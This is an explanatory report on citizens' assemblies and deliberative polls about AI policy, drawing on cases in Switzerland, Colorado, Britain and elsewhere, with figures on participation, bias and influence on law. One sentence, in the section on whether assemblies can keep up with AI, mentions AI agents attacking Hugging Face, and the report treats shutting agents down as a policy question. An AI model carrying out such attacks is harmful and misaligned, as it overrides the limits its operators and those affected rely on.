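| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
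| From Vaud, the canton around Lausanne | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

With so few members, each percentage depends on a handful of people. The 8.1% on the right is three people.

On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion and heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center. They also questioned two national MPs, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. On the second day, they heard more from experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups, which they reduced to five on the third. They spent the last day writing proposals. Facilitators edited the text on a large screen while everyone watched. Members voted where they couldn't agree, and they didn't use AI for any of the work.

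EPFL counts 20 proposals, although the English translation prints 19. They include:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses
- a label to certify that a human made something
- a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI
- an independent body to audit whether AI is used ethically
- more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people keep meeting in person

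The last one shows that an assembly can raise topics few pollsters would think to include in a survey about AI. The members brought up scouts because they feared a world in which people spend too much of their lives with machines.

None of the proposals deals directly with loss of control, even though most survey respondents were very worried about it. In their opening message, members did ask for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". These 40 people may have cared less about the subject than the 734 survey respondents did, or found it harder to turn into a proposal. The experts' choice of topics may also have mattered. Salathé's introduction covered AI's history, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects.

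### Other assemblies, polls and stakeholder events

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has worked with Stanford on several large deliberative polls, which it calls community forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one held in October 2023 on AI chatbots. The forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Gaps in opinion between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't narrowed after the discussions. Majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to remember past conversations and behave like humans, provided users knew about it.

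In November 2025, a newer forum backed by several companies, including Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal as well as Meta, brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but warier about medicine and money. They became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms to agents that guess.

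Public bodies have tended to choose citizens' assemblies and to ask more local questions. In the spring of 2026, 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, recommended how the county administration should use AI (Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, an assembly of 78 people recommended a chatbot for care (Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*).

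| Event | Method | People taking part | Scheduled time for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | Deliberative poll | 1,545 | 3.8 hours |
| US poll on AI policies, 2025 | Deliberative poll | 202, plus 52 from Colorado | 2.5 hours |
| Companies' forum on AI agents, 2025 | Deliberative poll | 503 | 2.5 hours |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Citizens' assembly | 40 | Four days |
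| Snohomish County, 2026 | Citizens' assembly | 29 | About 40 hours |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2026 | Citizens' assembly | 78 | Eight days |

The poll times, from Gelauff and colleagues, cover only the small-group discussions. Even so, the 29 people in Snohomish County spent a total of about 1,160 hours on AI, roughly three times the combined hours that participants in the national poll spent in its discussion rooms. A poll is better for estimating how many people hold a view, while an assembly is better for working out a policy in detail.

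Some events described as assemblies don't select participants by lottery. In Edinburgh, 99 people from government, the National Health Service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public met for a day in what the organisers correctly called a stakeholder assembly. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that their recommendations included a legal requirement that companies show a public benefit before they can use Scottish health data. One of their main recommendations was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. People who run hospitals and banks may know better than a random group which rules would work, but many of them work for organisations that the rules would affect, and their agreement isn't evidence of what the public would think.

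### Who accepts the invitation

Few people accept an invitation to an assembly. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 376 of the 5,000 people invited applied, or 7.5%. In Switzerland, only 2.5% of the 7,000 people invited volunteered. About a quarter of those invited to Verian's British poll on AI took part, but they only had to fill in a questionnaire.

Quotas correct for the characteristics that organisers measure and use. Suppose half the population is keen on AI and half is not, and the keen half is twice as likely to volunteer. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be keen, and choosing the right number of women, pensioners and graduates from them will barely change that share. The Swiss organisers could have corrected for this, because they had asked all 734 respondents for their opinions of AI before the draw. They don't report setting a target for those opinions.

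Money and practical help can bring in people who would otherwise stay away. For a deliberative poll on California ballot measures, Stanford's lab pays participants for about a day and a half of their time, covers child and elder care and, if necessary, speeds up their internet connection, according to democracy.community. But this help doesn't create an interest in AI. The Swiss organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who didn't feel they knew enough about it, and researchers studying the public most need to hear from those people.

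### Who writes the briefing

People's views tend to follow what they have just read, so the choice of briefing matters. In *People Shaping AI*, the lab reports that academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. This protects reasonably well against a biased briefing, but less well against a narrow agenda. A company that wants to sell AI agents has good reason to ask how they should behave, but less reason to ask whether it should build them. Meta's later forum with Stanford was also about a product Meta sells, AI-powered wearable devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*).

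Universities have interests too. EPFL's AI Center organised and helped to fund the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the introduction, which covered Swiss AI projects. The members then proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to develop. They may well have proposed this anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject find it hard to notice what a speaker left out. A simple remedy would be for someone with no stake in research funding to choose the speakers.

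Stanford's lab also has an interest in showing that deliberation works. Fishkin owns the trademark on "Deliberative Polling", and the fees pay for the lab's research. The lab says all its experiments produced dramatic and statistically significant changes of opinion. The selected results it publishes with that statement give before-and-after figures but omit the control groups, so they may overstate the effect.

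### Group pressure

People may change their answers because they heard a good argument or because they don't want to be the odd one out. Deliberative polls reduce the pressure to conform by asking for opinions in a questionnaire rather than in front of the group. The Swiss assembly voted on its proposals, so it relied more on good facilitation. Members did an exercise on who tends to dominate a conversation, and afterwards rated the discussions 10.1 out of 11 for respect.

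*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some evidence on which explanation is right. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal during discussion tended to shift towards it afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, as one would expect if arguments persuade people, but it was no stronger for new arguments than for familiar ones. Conformity could also explain part of the pattern, because a group that already leans towards a proposal will voice more support for it, and its supporters may have more practice at defending it.

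Group influence also makes the results less precise. If 12 people discuss a law together and one of them is very persuasive, their answers afterwards are no longer 12 independent opinions. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people in each group and $\rho$ measures how alike their answers are. With groups of 12 and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05, the divisor is 1.55, so the 202 participants in the national poll would give about as much precision as 130 independent respondents. The margin of error on the comparison with the control group would rise from about ±9 points to ±10.

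Some opinions are harder to change than others. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024, where participants' average score on one statement rose from −0.17 to 0.69, a large move towards agreement. But only 30% changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. That question resembles an old political argument about the role of the state, on which many people already had a view. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes a similar limit in earlier research, where deliberation brought opponents closer together on complicated policies rather than on issues tied to their identity.

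### Do people learn, and do the changes last?

*DeliberationBench* reports that participants in earlier deliberative polls on other subjects answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. There is less evidence for AI. EPFL's final report on the Swiss assembly covers members' opinions and satisfaction but includes no test of what they had learned, so it doesn't show whether four days with experts corrects the belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database.

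The best evidence that deliberation has lasting effects comes from studies of politics in general. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2024) found that a year later, participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes a larger experiment, also with a follow-up after a year. However, voting differs from holding an opinion on AI agents, and participants may have voted differently because the weekend made them more interested in politics.

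It isn't clear that opinions about AI should last. People who discussed chatbots in October 2023 were judging systems that companies have since replaced. If they still held the same views today, that might only mean they hadn't kept up. A better test would bring some of them back, show them current systems and see whether they reason about those systems more carefully than people who never took part.

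### Conclusions that recur

Participants in very different events accept AI more readily when a person stays in charge. Members of the Swiss assembly wanted control over AI rather than dependence on it, and the Americans and Indians who discussed agents wanted to approve important actions themselves. Participants ask for disclosure nearly as often. Those in Meta's 2023 forum accepted humanlike chatbots if users knew what they were talking to, and the Swiss assembly wanted labels that distinguish human work from AI work. Before the assembly met, 90% of the Swiss survey respondents already wanted AI systems to identify themselves, so deliberation didn't create this demand but added suggestions for how a label might work.

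In both Norway and Switzerland, people became more favourable to AI. The Swiss result is weaker because it comes from 39 members' answers to an exit survey, with no control group. In Bryson Gillette's survey, by contrast, people who knew more about AI were more worried about it. The results probably differ because the subjects did. The Norwegians discussed particular public services and the Swiss spent much of their time on jobs, education and copyright, while Bryson Gillette asked about Superhuman AI. People can come to like the idea of software that helps to place refugees and still want nobody to build a superintelligence. To learn what the public would think about superintelligence after a few days of study, somebody would have to hold an assembly on it and give sceptics and alarmed experts equal time.

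Participants also tend to recommend more participation. In Britain in 2023, the People's Panel on AI asked for a continued national conversation on AI that would include keeping the panel itself, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023). The Swiss members listed citizens' assemblies among the ways to check whether a national AI strategy is working. They seem to have enjoyed their own assembly, as nobody gave the final report a negative rating, but people who volunteer for two weekends of discussion were already likely to want more of it.

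## When does public deliberation influence AI policy?

A government can ignore the conclusions of a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll unless it has agreed beforehand to respond. Recommendations are most likely to influence policy when the body that asked for them has the power to adopt them, has promised to reply by a certain date and receives them before it decides. The Stanford poll on Colorado's AI Act and the Swiss assembly on AI were well timed, but universities organised them and no government had publicly promised to respond.

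### What counts as adopting a proposal

In 2012 Ireland's parliament set up a Convention on the Constitution with 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to respond to each report within four months and, if it accepted a recommendation, to say when it would hold a referendum. Some responses came late, but critics could point to the missed deadlines.

It is hard to count how many recommendations a government has adopted. The Irish convention recommended same-sex marriage, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates and a voting age of 16. On the same day in May 2015, voters approved same-sex marriage and overwhelmingly rejected the lower age for presidential candidates. The government promised a referendum on the voting age but later dropped it. It therefore held referendums on two of these three recommendations, but only one led to a change in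 the constitution.

Governments also adopt proposals in weakened form. France's climate convention of 150 citizens proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. Ministers and campaigners can therefore disagree about whether the proposal was adopted. If a government adopts ten of an assembly's 100 proposals in full, weakens 40 and rejects 50, the assembly's success rate is 10% counting only full adoptions and 50% counting weakened ones too.

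Even when a government adopts a recommendation in full, that doesn't prove the deliberation influenced it, because the government may have wanted the policy anyway. The Labour Party, then the junior partner in Ireland's government, already favoured same-sex marriage. The convention may have mattered mainly by reassuring nervous politicians in other parties that ordinary people would support the change after discussing it.

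### What happened to the Colorado AI Act

The law that Stanford's participants discussed never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 but expressed "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Businesses said it went too far and would lead to job losses. They and the legislature failed to agree on changes in 2025, so the legislature postponed the law to June 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court, and Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that the state's attorney general had agreed to suspend enforcement.

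On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people and focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in late November, in *A view from DC*, that the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

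A working group convened by Governor Polis, with members from technology companies and consumer organisations, drafted most of the bill. The group had met in private since October 2025, the month of the Stanford poll, and agreed unanimously the following March, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Westword found the bill virtually identical to the group's draft, with one exception. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) instead credits a bipartisan legislative committee. Axios reported the bill's introduction on 3 May, and it had passed both chambers by the following Saturday, according to a Denver Post story in the Miami Herald (2026).

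There is no public sign that the Stanford poll influenced any of this. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said it wanted to consult the public on the future of AI regulation, but it named no Colorado official who had asked for the results or agreed to respond to them. Members of the working group may have read the results anyway. If they didn't, an unusually good opportunity was lost, because the group spent about five months deciding the same questions the participants had discussed.

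Comparing the poll's results with the new law wouldn't show whether the poll influenced it. The law still requires businesses to tell people when they use AI in decisions about jobs, health care and housing, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. If participants had supported this, a simple count of matches would include it as a success for deliberation, even though the 2024 act already included notices to consumers. That act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, also told Birkeland (2026), in *AI policy group makes recommendations*, that informing consumers and letting them correct mistakes were his "core values".

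Organised interests had a much clearer route into the decision. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both spoke in favour of the bill. On 4 September, the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, sent the state comments on its draft rules for applying the law. A revised draft came out on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledges in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the revised draft contains "a number of constructive revisions" in response to the September comments, and asks for at least another 12 months to comply. Organisers of a deliberative poll could also send their results to a formal consultation, which has a named recipient and a deadline.

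### The Swiss proposals and other traces

The EPFL AI Center published the Swiss assembly's 20 proposals in February 2026. In its report, the center promises to publicise them and explore how future debates could use them. In the center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, co-director Marcel Salathé says he hopes to extend the exercise to the whole country, but none of this commits the government to act.

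The government was preparing AI legislation at the same time. Five days before the assembly first met, the Federal Office of Justice held a participatory working day on how to implement the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The office must produce a draft law by the end of 2026, according to its *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre 2025*. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that in October the government reviewed its plan for binding rules alongside guidelines and voluntary commitments. The assembly published its proposals about ten months before the draft's deadline, but there is no public sign that the government has replied to them.

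The members could also ask either of the two national MPs who answered their questions on the first day to raise a proposal in parliament. Swiss voters can also force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. Participants in a Swiss assembly on health presented their report to Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, one of the seven members of the Swiss government, in May 2025, according to the Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau, a research centre. A minister who accepts a report doesn't have to follow it, but people then know whom to ask about it.

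Government sponsorship is not enough if public deliberation happens too late. According to Missions Publiques, a consultancy that runs such events, Belgium's federal government convened a citizens' panel on AI for its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and the panel met over three weekends. But EU negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023. The panel came too late to influence the Act, which was the most important law, though it could still influence later policy.

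Companies can act on public input without waiting for lawmakers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules and later said that the exercise had informed one new principle, about respecting disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. The influence is small but unusually easy to trace. However, participants voted on short statements online rather than studying the subject together, and Anthropic alone decided what to keep.

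### What legislators think of citizens' assemblies

Most members of the UK's four legislatures are willing to take part in deliberation, but fewer expect much from it. Savanta surveyed them in autumn 2025 for Carnegie UK, a charity that promotes citizens' assemblies. The questions were about deliberation in general, not deliberation on AI. The table's figures come from Carnegie UK's *Parliamentarians’ perspectives on deliberative democracy* (2026).

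| | UK Parliament | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members surveyed | 100 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Had heard of deliberative democracy | 69% | 84% | 76% | 56% |
| Have taken part or would consider it | 64% | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| It would increase trust in democratic institutions | 35% | 44% | 44% | 56% |
| It would help resolve entrenched problems | 28% | 36% | 32% | 53% |
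| It would duplicate elected members' work | 45% | 26% | 17% | 36% |

(Savanta's own page gives 27 members for Wales.)

The small samples are more informative than they look because the legislatures are also small. Thirty interviews normally give a margin of error of ±18 points, but Savanta interviewed half of the Welsh parliament, which then had only 60 members. Multiplying the usual margin by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, where $N$ is the number of members and $n$ the number interviewed, corrects for this and gives about ±13 points for Wales and ±9 for the UK Parliament. The 28-point gap between Welsh and UK members on duplication is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 8-point gap between UK and Scottish members on entrenched problems easily could be.

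These margins assume random selection. Carnegie UK says the respondents were not self-selected, because members of Savanta's panels don't know in advance what a survey will be about. That rules out one kind of bias, but politicians still chose to join the panel, and those who did may be more interested in public opinion than their colleagues.

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly knew the least about deliberation but expected the most from it. Perhaps they would welcome any way around a deadlock, since disputes between their parties have repeatedly shut the Assembly down. At Westminster, 39% of Labour MPs and 13% of Conservatives thought deliberation would increase trust. Conservatives hold just under a fifth of the seats, so the 13% is probably two or three MPs.

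Experience of public deliberation may make politicians more favourable to it. About half of the MPs who had taken part in or observed a deliberative process thought deliberation would help with entrenched problems, compared with about a quarter of other MPs. But few MPs had any experience, sympathetic MPs are more likely to seek it, and in Scotland, members with experience were slightly less hopeful than those without.

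Carnegie UK's *Poll reveals politicians’ attitudes toward initiatives like citizens’ juries* (2026) emphasises that most politicians are open to working with such groups. But only 21% of MPs rated the UK Parliament's capacity to adopt and act on recommendations at seven or more out of ten, which matters more if recommendations are to become law. Members in all four legislatures most often blamed existing procedures and a lack of time and money. One Labour MP complained of a "lack of successful case studies proving their value", and this fairly describes the record on AI.

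### Can assemblies keep up with AI?

Assemblies are usually faster than legislation, though critics argue that AI changes faster than an assembly can meet. The Swiss members' report appeared three months after they first met in November 2025, long enough for companies to release new models. Colorado needed two years to replace a law that never took effect, and an assembly could have met several times in that period.

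Online methods are quicker still. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes a process that produced guidelines for AI assistants with more than 1,500 people in two weeks. It cost about $10,000, or less than $7 per person, which is far too little to give participants four days with experts. Between 75% and 81% of the public supported the guidelines. This suggests that a quick process can find common ground, but it doesn't show that one can resolve a hard disagreement.

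An assembly could have decided when a company must shut its agents down and whom the company must tell, but it would have had to do so before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because no assembly could have met during the attack. Questions like these also go out of date more slowly than facts about particular models. For example, whether a rejected tenant deserves an explanation doesn't depend on which software rejected them.

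### Which questions suit an assembly

Another common objection is that AI is too technical for ordinary people. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most voters know too little to exercise political power well. But the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2012) that a diverse group of ordinary people can make better decisions than a group of similar experts, because its members notice different things. She draws on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who assume that everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody has found it. That assumption is reasonable for choosing the clearest warning label, but doubtful for estimating whether a model could help to build a biological weapon, since a layperson can't easily tell a good estimate from a bad one.

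Assemblies should therefore leave technical estimates to specialists and concentrate on how to respond to them. Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If specialists put the chance of a disaster somewhere between 1% and 10%, an assembly would add little by voting on the right number. It could say whether getting new medicines a few years earlier would justify even a 1% chance. It could also say whether a regulator with a limited budget should first tackle fraud, job losses or loss of control.

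Fairness is a good subject for public deliberation because technical work can show that people have to choose. For example, a landlord might use software that recommends rejecting applicants who would fall behind on the rent. Each of two groups has 100 applicants. In both groups, the software flags 80% of those who would fall behind, and 80% of those it flags would fall behind.

| | Group A | Group B |
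| --- | --- | --- |
| Would fall behind on rent | 50 | 20 |
| Software rejects correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Software rejects wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Would pay reliably | 50 | 80 |
| Reliable tenants wrongly rejected | 20% | 5% |

The software is equally accurate about both groups in one sense, yet it wrongly rejects reliable tenants in Group A four times as often as those in the other group. Computer scientists proved in 2016 that, except in special cases, no risk score can satisfy every reasonable test of fairness when the underlying rates differ between groups. An expert can explain this to an assembly in half an hour, but choosing which kind of fairness the law should protect is a question of values.

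Policy questions usually mix facts with values, so organisers have to separate them. Whether governments should pause advanced AI depends on how likely a disaster is, whether a pause would work and how much benefit people would give up. An assembly could consider what it would recommend under several estimates, so that its advice would remain useful if specialists changed their minds.

### Who gave them the authority?

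Politicians often object that nobody elected the members of an assembly. A Scottish National Party member told Savanta that participants' opinions "are interesting but should not carry too much weight". A Conservative MP said that "parliament is already representative".

The political theorist Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that participants in an assembly learn things other citizens don't, so by the end they may no longer think like the public they are supposed to represent. If their recommendations became law automatically, everyone else would have to obey conclusions they had no part in reaching and might reject. Lafont would still use assemblies to start public debate and challenge bad policies, but not to replace decisions by the wider public.

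Landemore answers in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections give power mostly to people with money, connections and confidence, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance. She would let randomly selected assemblies help make laws. This would be fair if everyone accepted the invitation, but only 2.5% of those invited to the Swiss assembly volunteered, so the equality was mostly theoretical. For now, Lafont's objection is a good reason to keep assemblies advisory. Ireland let the whole electorate decide on constitutional changes, and voters disagreed with the convention about the age limit for presidents.

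With AI, however, the alternative to an unelected assembly is often a company, which is also unelected. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Alice Siu, associate director of Stanford's lab, points out that small groups inside companies often decide privately how AI should behave. An assembly has at least as good a claim as a company's staff to advise on how a chatbot should treat teenagers.

### Sponsors who ignore or exploit the results

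Sponsors can easily ignore recommendations they dislike and advertise those they like. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers aren't really listening to citizens' concerns about AI and should rethink when and how they consult the public. Carnegie UK's *Rebuilding trust in politics and government in 2026* (2026) warns that participants' goodwill can fade if nobody acts on their recommendations, and that consultation without accountability may be tokenistic.

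Organisers can make both abuses harder by getting the sponsor to agree to written terms before they send invitations. The sponsor could promise to publish every result, answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any refusal. An independent committee could approve the agenda and the briefing. A promise to adopt everything is less credible, and President Emmanuel Macron would have done better to promise the French climate convention a reasoned reply. He said he would pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others, and many participants felt betrayed.

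### A standing assembly on AI

A permanent assembly would already have members and staff when a new problem arose, and it could check what happened to its earlier advice. Belgium has two models. In the small German-speaking community, a permanent citizens' council can call an assembly on a topic and send the recommendations to the responsible parliamentary committee. The Brussels region puts randomly selected citizens and MPs on the same committees. King's College London reports that participants in both are positive about the experience, but educated people and those in less remote areas accept the invitation more often.

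Brussels includes MPs in deliberation, which partly answers the complaint about duplicated work, because the people who will later vote on a proposal have helped to write it. But the MPs may also dominate the discussion. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes another Belgian proposal, which would let a permanent body of citizens decide whether an issue goes to a referendum, so that an assembly could force a decision without making it itself.

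Members who served for years on a standing assembly on AI would gain expertise but might become insiders, and AI companies would have good reason to court them. Replacing a third of the members each year would limit these risks while preserving some experience. *Blueprints for democratic wellbeing* (Escobar and Elstub, 2026) sets out ways to build citizen deliberation into the UK's four parliaments. It would be sensible to try AI as one of the first subjects there before setting up a separate institution. Any national plan in the United States would have less to build on. Lukensmeyer (2026) finds that local and state governments are experimenting widely with public participation, but the national government has not yet taken it up.

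### Global deliberation

People everywhere could suffer from an accident with advanced AI, but most of them have no vote in the countries where companies build it. A report summarised by Longterm Wiki offers five ways to involve them:

- citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly could meet on AI
- organisers could hold a series of linked dialogues around the world
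- many people could contribute through an online process
- assemblies on other subjects could take up AI questions

A representative global assembly of 100 people would include about 18 from India, 17 from China and only four from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. This makeup is a good reason to hold an assembly, but it is also the main obstacle to its success, because the governments with the most power over AI would have the least reason to accept its advice. A Global Assembly on climate change presented its conclusions at the COP26 summit in 2021, but no one there was required to respond. Having citizens review an AI summit or scientific report seems most practical, because the hosts or authors could agree in advance to reply.

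### AI tools for deliberation

AI could make large deliberations cheaper. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how AI tools sort thousands of comments into themes while keeping minority views visible. Engaged California, a state programme, first dealt with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Washington, D.C., has used a platform on which a chatbot asks people about their views, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests letting the wider public use AI to help set an assembly's agenda, which would weaken the sponsor's control over the questions.

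Participants seem to like some of these tools. *Lost in Translation* cites research in which more than 80% of one system's users felt "more heard" than in an ordinary online chat. But this is little evidence of influence, because people can feel heard by software even if no official reads what they write.

Using AI to deliberate on AI also creates a conflict of interest. If people are discussing how strictly to regulate a company, that company's model shouldn't be the only one summarising their comments. A slight slant would be hard to spot in a summary of 20,000 contributions. Organisers could publish the originals and have people classify a random sample of 400, which would give a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points on how common each view is. If the AI's summary differed by more than that, they would know to check it before giving it to the government.
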